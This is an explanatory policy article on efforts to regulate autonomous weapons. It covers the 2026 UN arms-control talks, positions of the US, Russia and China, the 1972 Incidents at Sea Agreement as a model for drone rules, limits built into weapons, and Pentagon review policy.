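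Under the final decision, a group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. They have not agreed that it will prohibit anything, and every party keeps its veto. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty.

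The United States argued for voluntary norms. It largely wants each state to set its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons and that any talks must also consider states' defence interests. Israel opposes binding rules too, while about 100 states support them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

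China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined as having several features at once, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so an off switch might be enough to make a weapon acceptable. China could therefore support a binding ban and keep nearly every autonomous weapon it is likely to want.

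States that want stronger rules could negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty without the largest military powers might still protect civilians and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind either side in a crisis over Taiwan.

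### Dialogue and the Political Declaration

Horowitz prefers confidence-building measures, such as notification, dialogue or agreed conduct, which lower the risk of war by accident or misreading. Rivals can adopt them without trusting each other much or giving up any weapons. He thinks even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and sixty countries had endorsed it by early 2026. These countries agree, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Russia and China did not endorse it.

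Their absence matters less than it would for a ban. If the United States tests its drones well, the drones are less likely to mistake sunlight for a missile launch, whatever China does. A rival benefits too, even if it has endorsed nothing. But better testing by one side cannot prevent faults that arise only when two rivals' systems interact. Horowitz has suggested an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for those faults, modelled on a Cold War arrangement between two navies.

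### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed and harassed each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low near an American aircraft carrier. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 to prevent such encounters from escalating.

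Under the agreement, ships had to keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, though it set no fixed distance. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and pilots could not practise attacks on those ships. Captains used agreed signals to announce what they were about to do, and each government gave several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. Neither navy had to give up a ship or stay out of any part of the high seas.

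The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985 and found that serious incidents had become less frequent. Better relations could explain some of the decline, since the two countries signed their first major nuclear arms agreement in the same week. But the yearly naval meetings continued when relations worsened in the early 1980s, which suggests that both navies valued them apart from the wider relationship.

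The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993. A new agreement with a similar gap would not cover the underwater drones that might one day threaten nuclear deterrence.

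Horowitz imagines the new agreement as a forum where states share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. It could also include rules of conduct, which would avoid much of the verification problem. For example, if drone boats had to stay 500 metres from foreign warships, a warship's crew could see and film a violation, so nobody would have to inspect the software. A navy could also correct a fault across its whole fleet with one software update, whereas the navies of 1972 had to persuade hundreds of captains.

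China's record raises doubts about how well this would work. In 1998 it signed an agreement with the United States to consult on safety at sea. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China cancelled talks under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. Chinese officials want American patrols near China's coast to stop, and have objected that safety rules encourage them.

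Moscow had less reason for that complaint because its own navy sailed near American ships all over the world. China may become more interested in talks as its fleet operates farther from home. Until then, Beijing can treat them as a favour and suspend them when relations get worse, so a crisis may begin when no talks are taking place. Rules that engineers have already written into the drones' software would still apply.

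### Limits built into the weapons

A military can also limit its own weapons without an agreement. A drone that shuts down after half an hour cannot sink a ship two weeks into a ceasefire, as the submersible does in Leys's story. But keeping a drone over an area for a whole day would then take 48 of them, one after another.

Limits on where autonomous weapons may operate restrict an attacker more than a defender. Taiwan would lose little by confining its drones to waters that an invasion fleet has to cross. A navy hunting ships in the open ocean would lose much more, because a ship sailing at 50 kilometres an hour can cross a 20-kilometre-wide zone in 24 minutes. If the defender announces the zone, other ships can avoid it, which makes an accidental attack less likely, but the enemy also learns which waters are safe.

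Rivals could give people more time by keeping their forces apart. The distance they need depends on the speed of the weapons.

| Weapon | Approximate speed | Distance that gives two minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 185 km/h | 6 km |
| Missile just below the speed of sound | 1,000 km/h | 33 km |
| Hypersonic missile | 6,100 km/h | 203 km |

Two navies could keep their drones six kilometres apart in a strait 150 kilometres wide, but the strait is too narrow for the last distance in the table. Separation also makes it harder to watch a rival or contest an island. If China's ships already surround the island, a rule requiring all forces to keep their distance from each other favours China.

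States can also limit how strongly a weapon system can respond without a person's approval. A navy that limits its software to launching 0.5 drones for each new enemy drone can keep an exchange from growing on its own, as long as its rival launches fewer than two for each one it detects. However, the limit weakens the navy's first response. If 100 drones attacked, the software would launch only 50 before an officer could send more.

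Two governments could agree to a pause like the trading halt in the 2010 flash crash, with their automated forces stopping for ten minutes whenever either side sends a signal over a hotline. But one side could attack for two minutes and then call a pause to keep what it had gained. Governments would therefore be unwise to rely on a pause once a war had begun. It is better suited to peacetime patrols, when neither side has planned to fight.

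### The Pentagon's review rules

American policy already includes limits of this kind. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the Pentagon must test the weapon's hardware and software, and that its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand.

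In the senior review, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. In a second review before fielding, the acquisition chief replaces the research chief. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, so the review could be weakest just before a war. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has not directly said that it deploys none.

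President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which ordered an update of these rules, also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was due by September 3, but no new text had been widely reported by then. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster, or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

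An update could also broaden the rules. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon might then have to review a major change to that software even if the drones stayed the same. The directive is public, so foreign governments will read the new text. If the Pentagon drops one of the two reviews, Chinese planners may expect to face American autonomous weapons sooner and may speed up work on their own.
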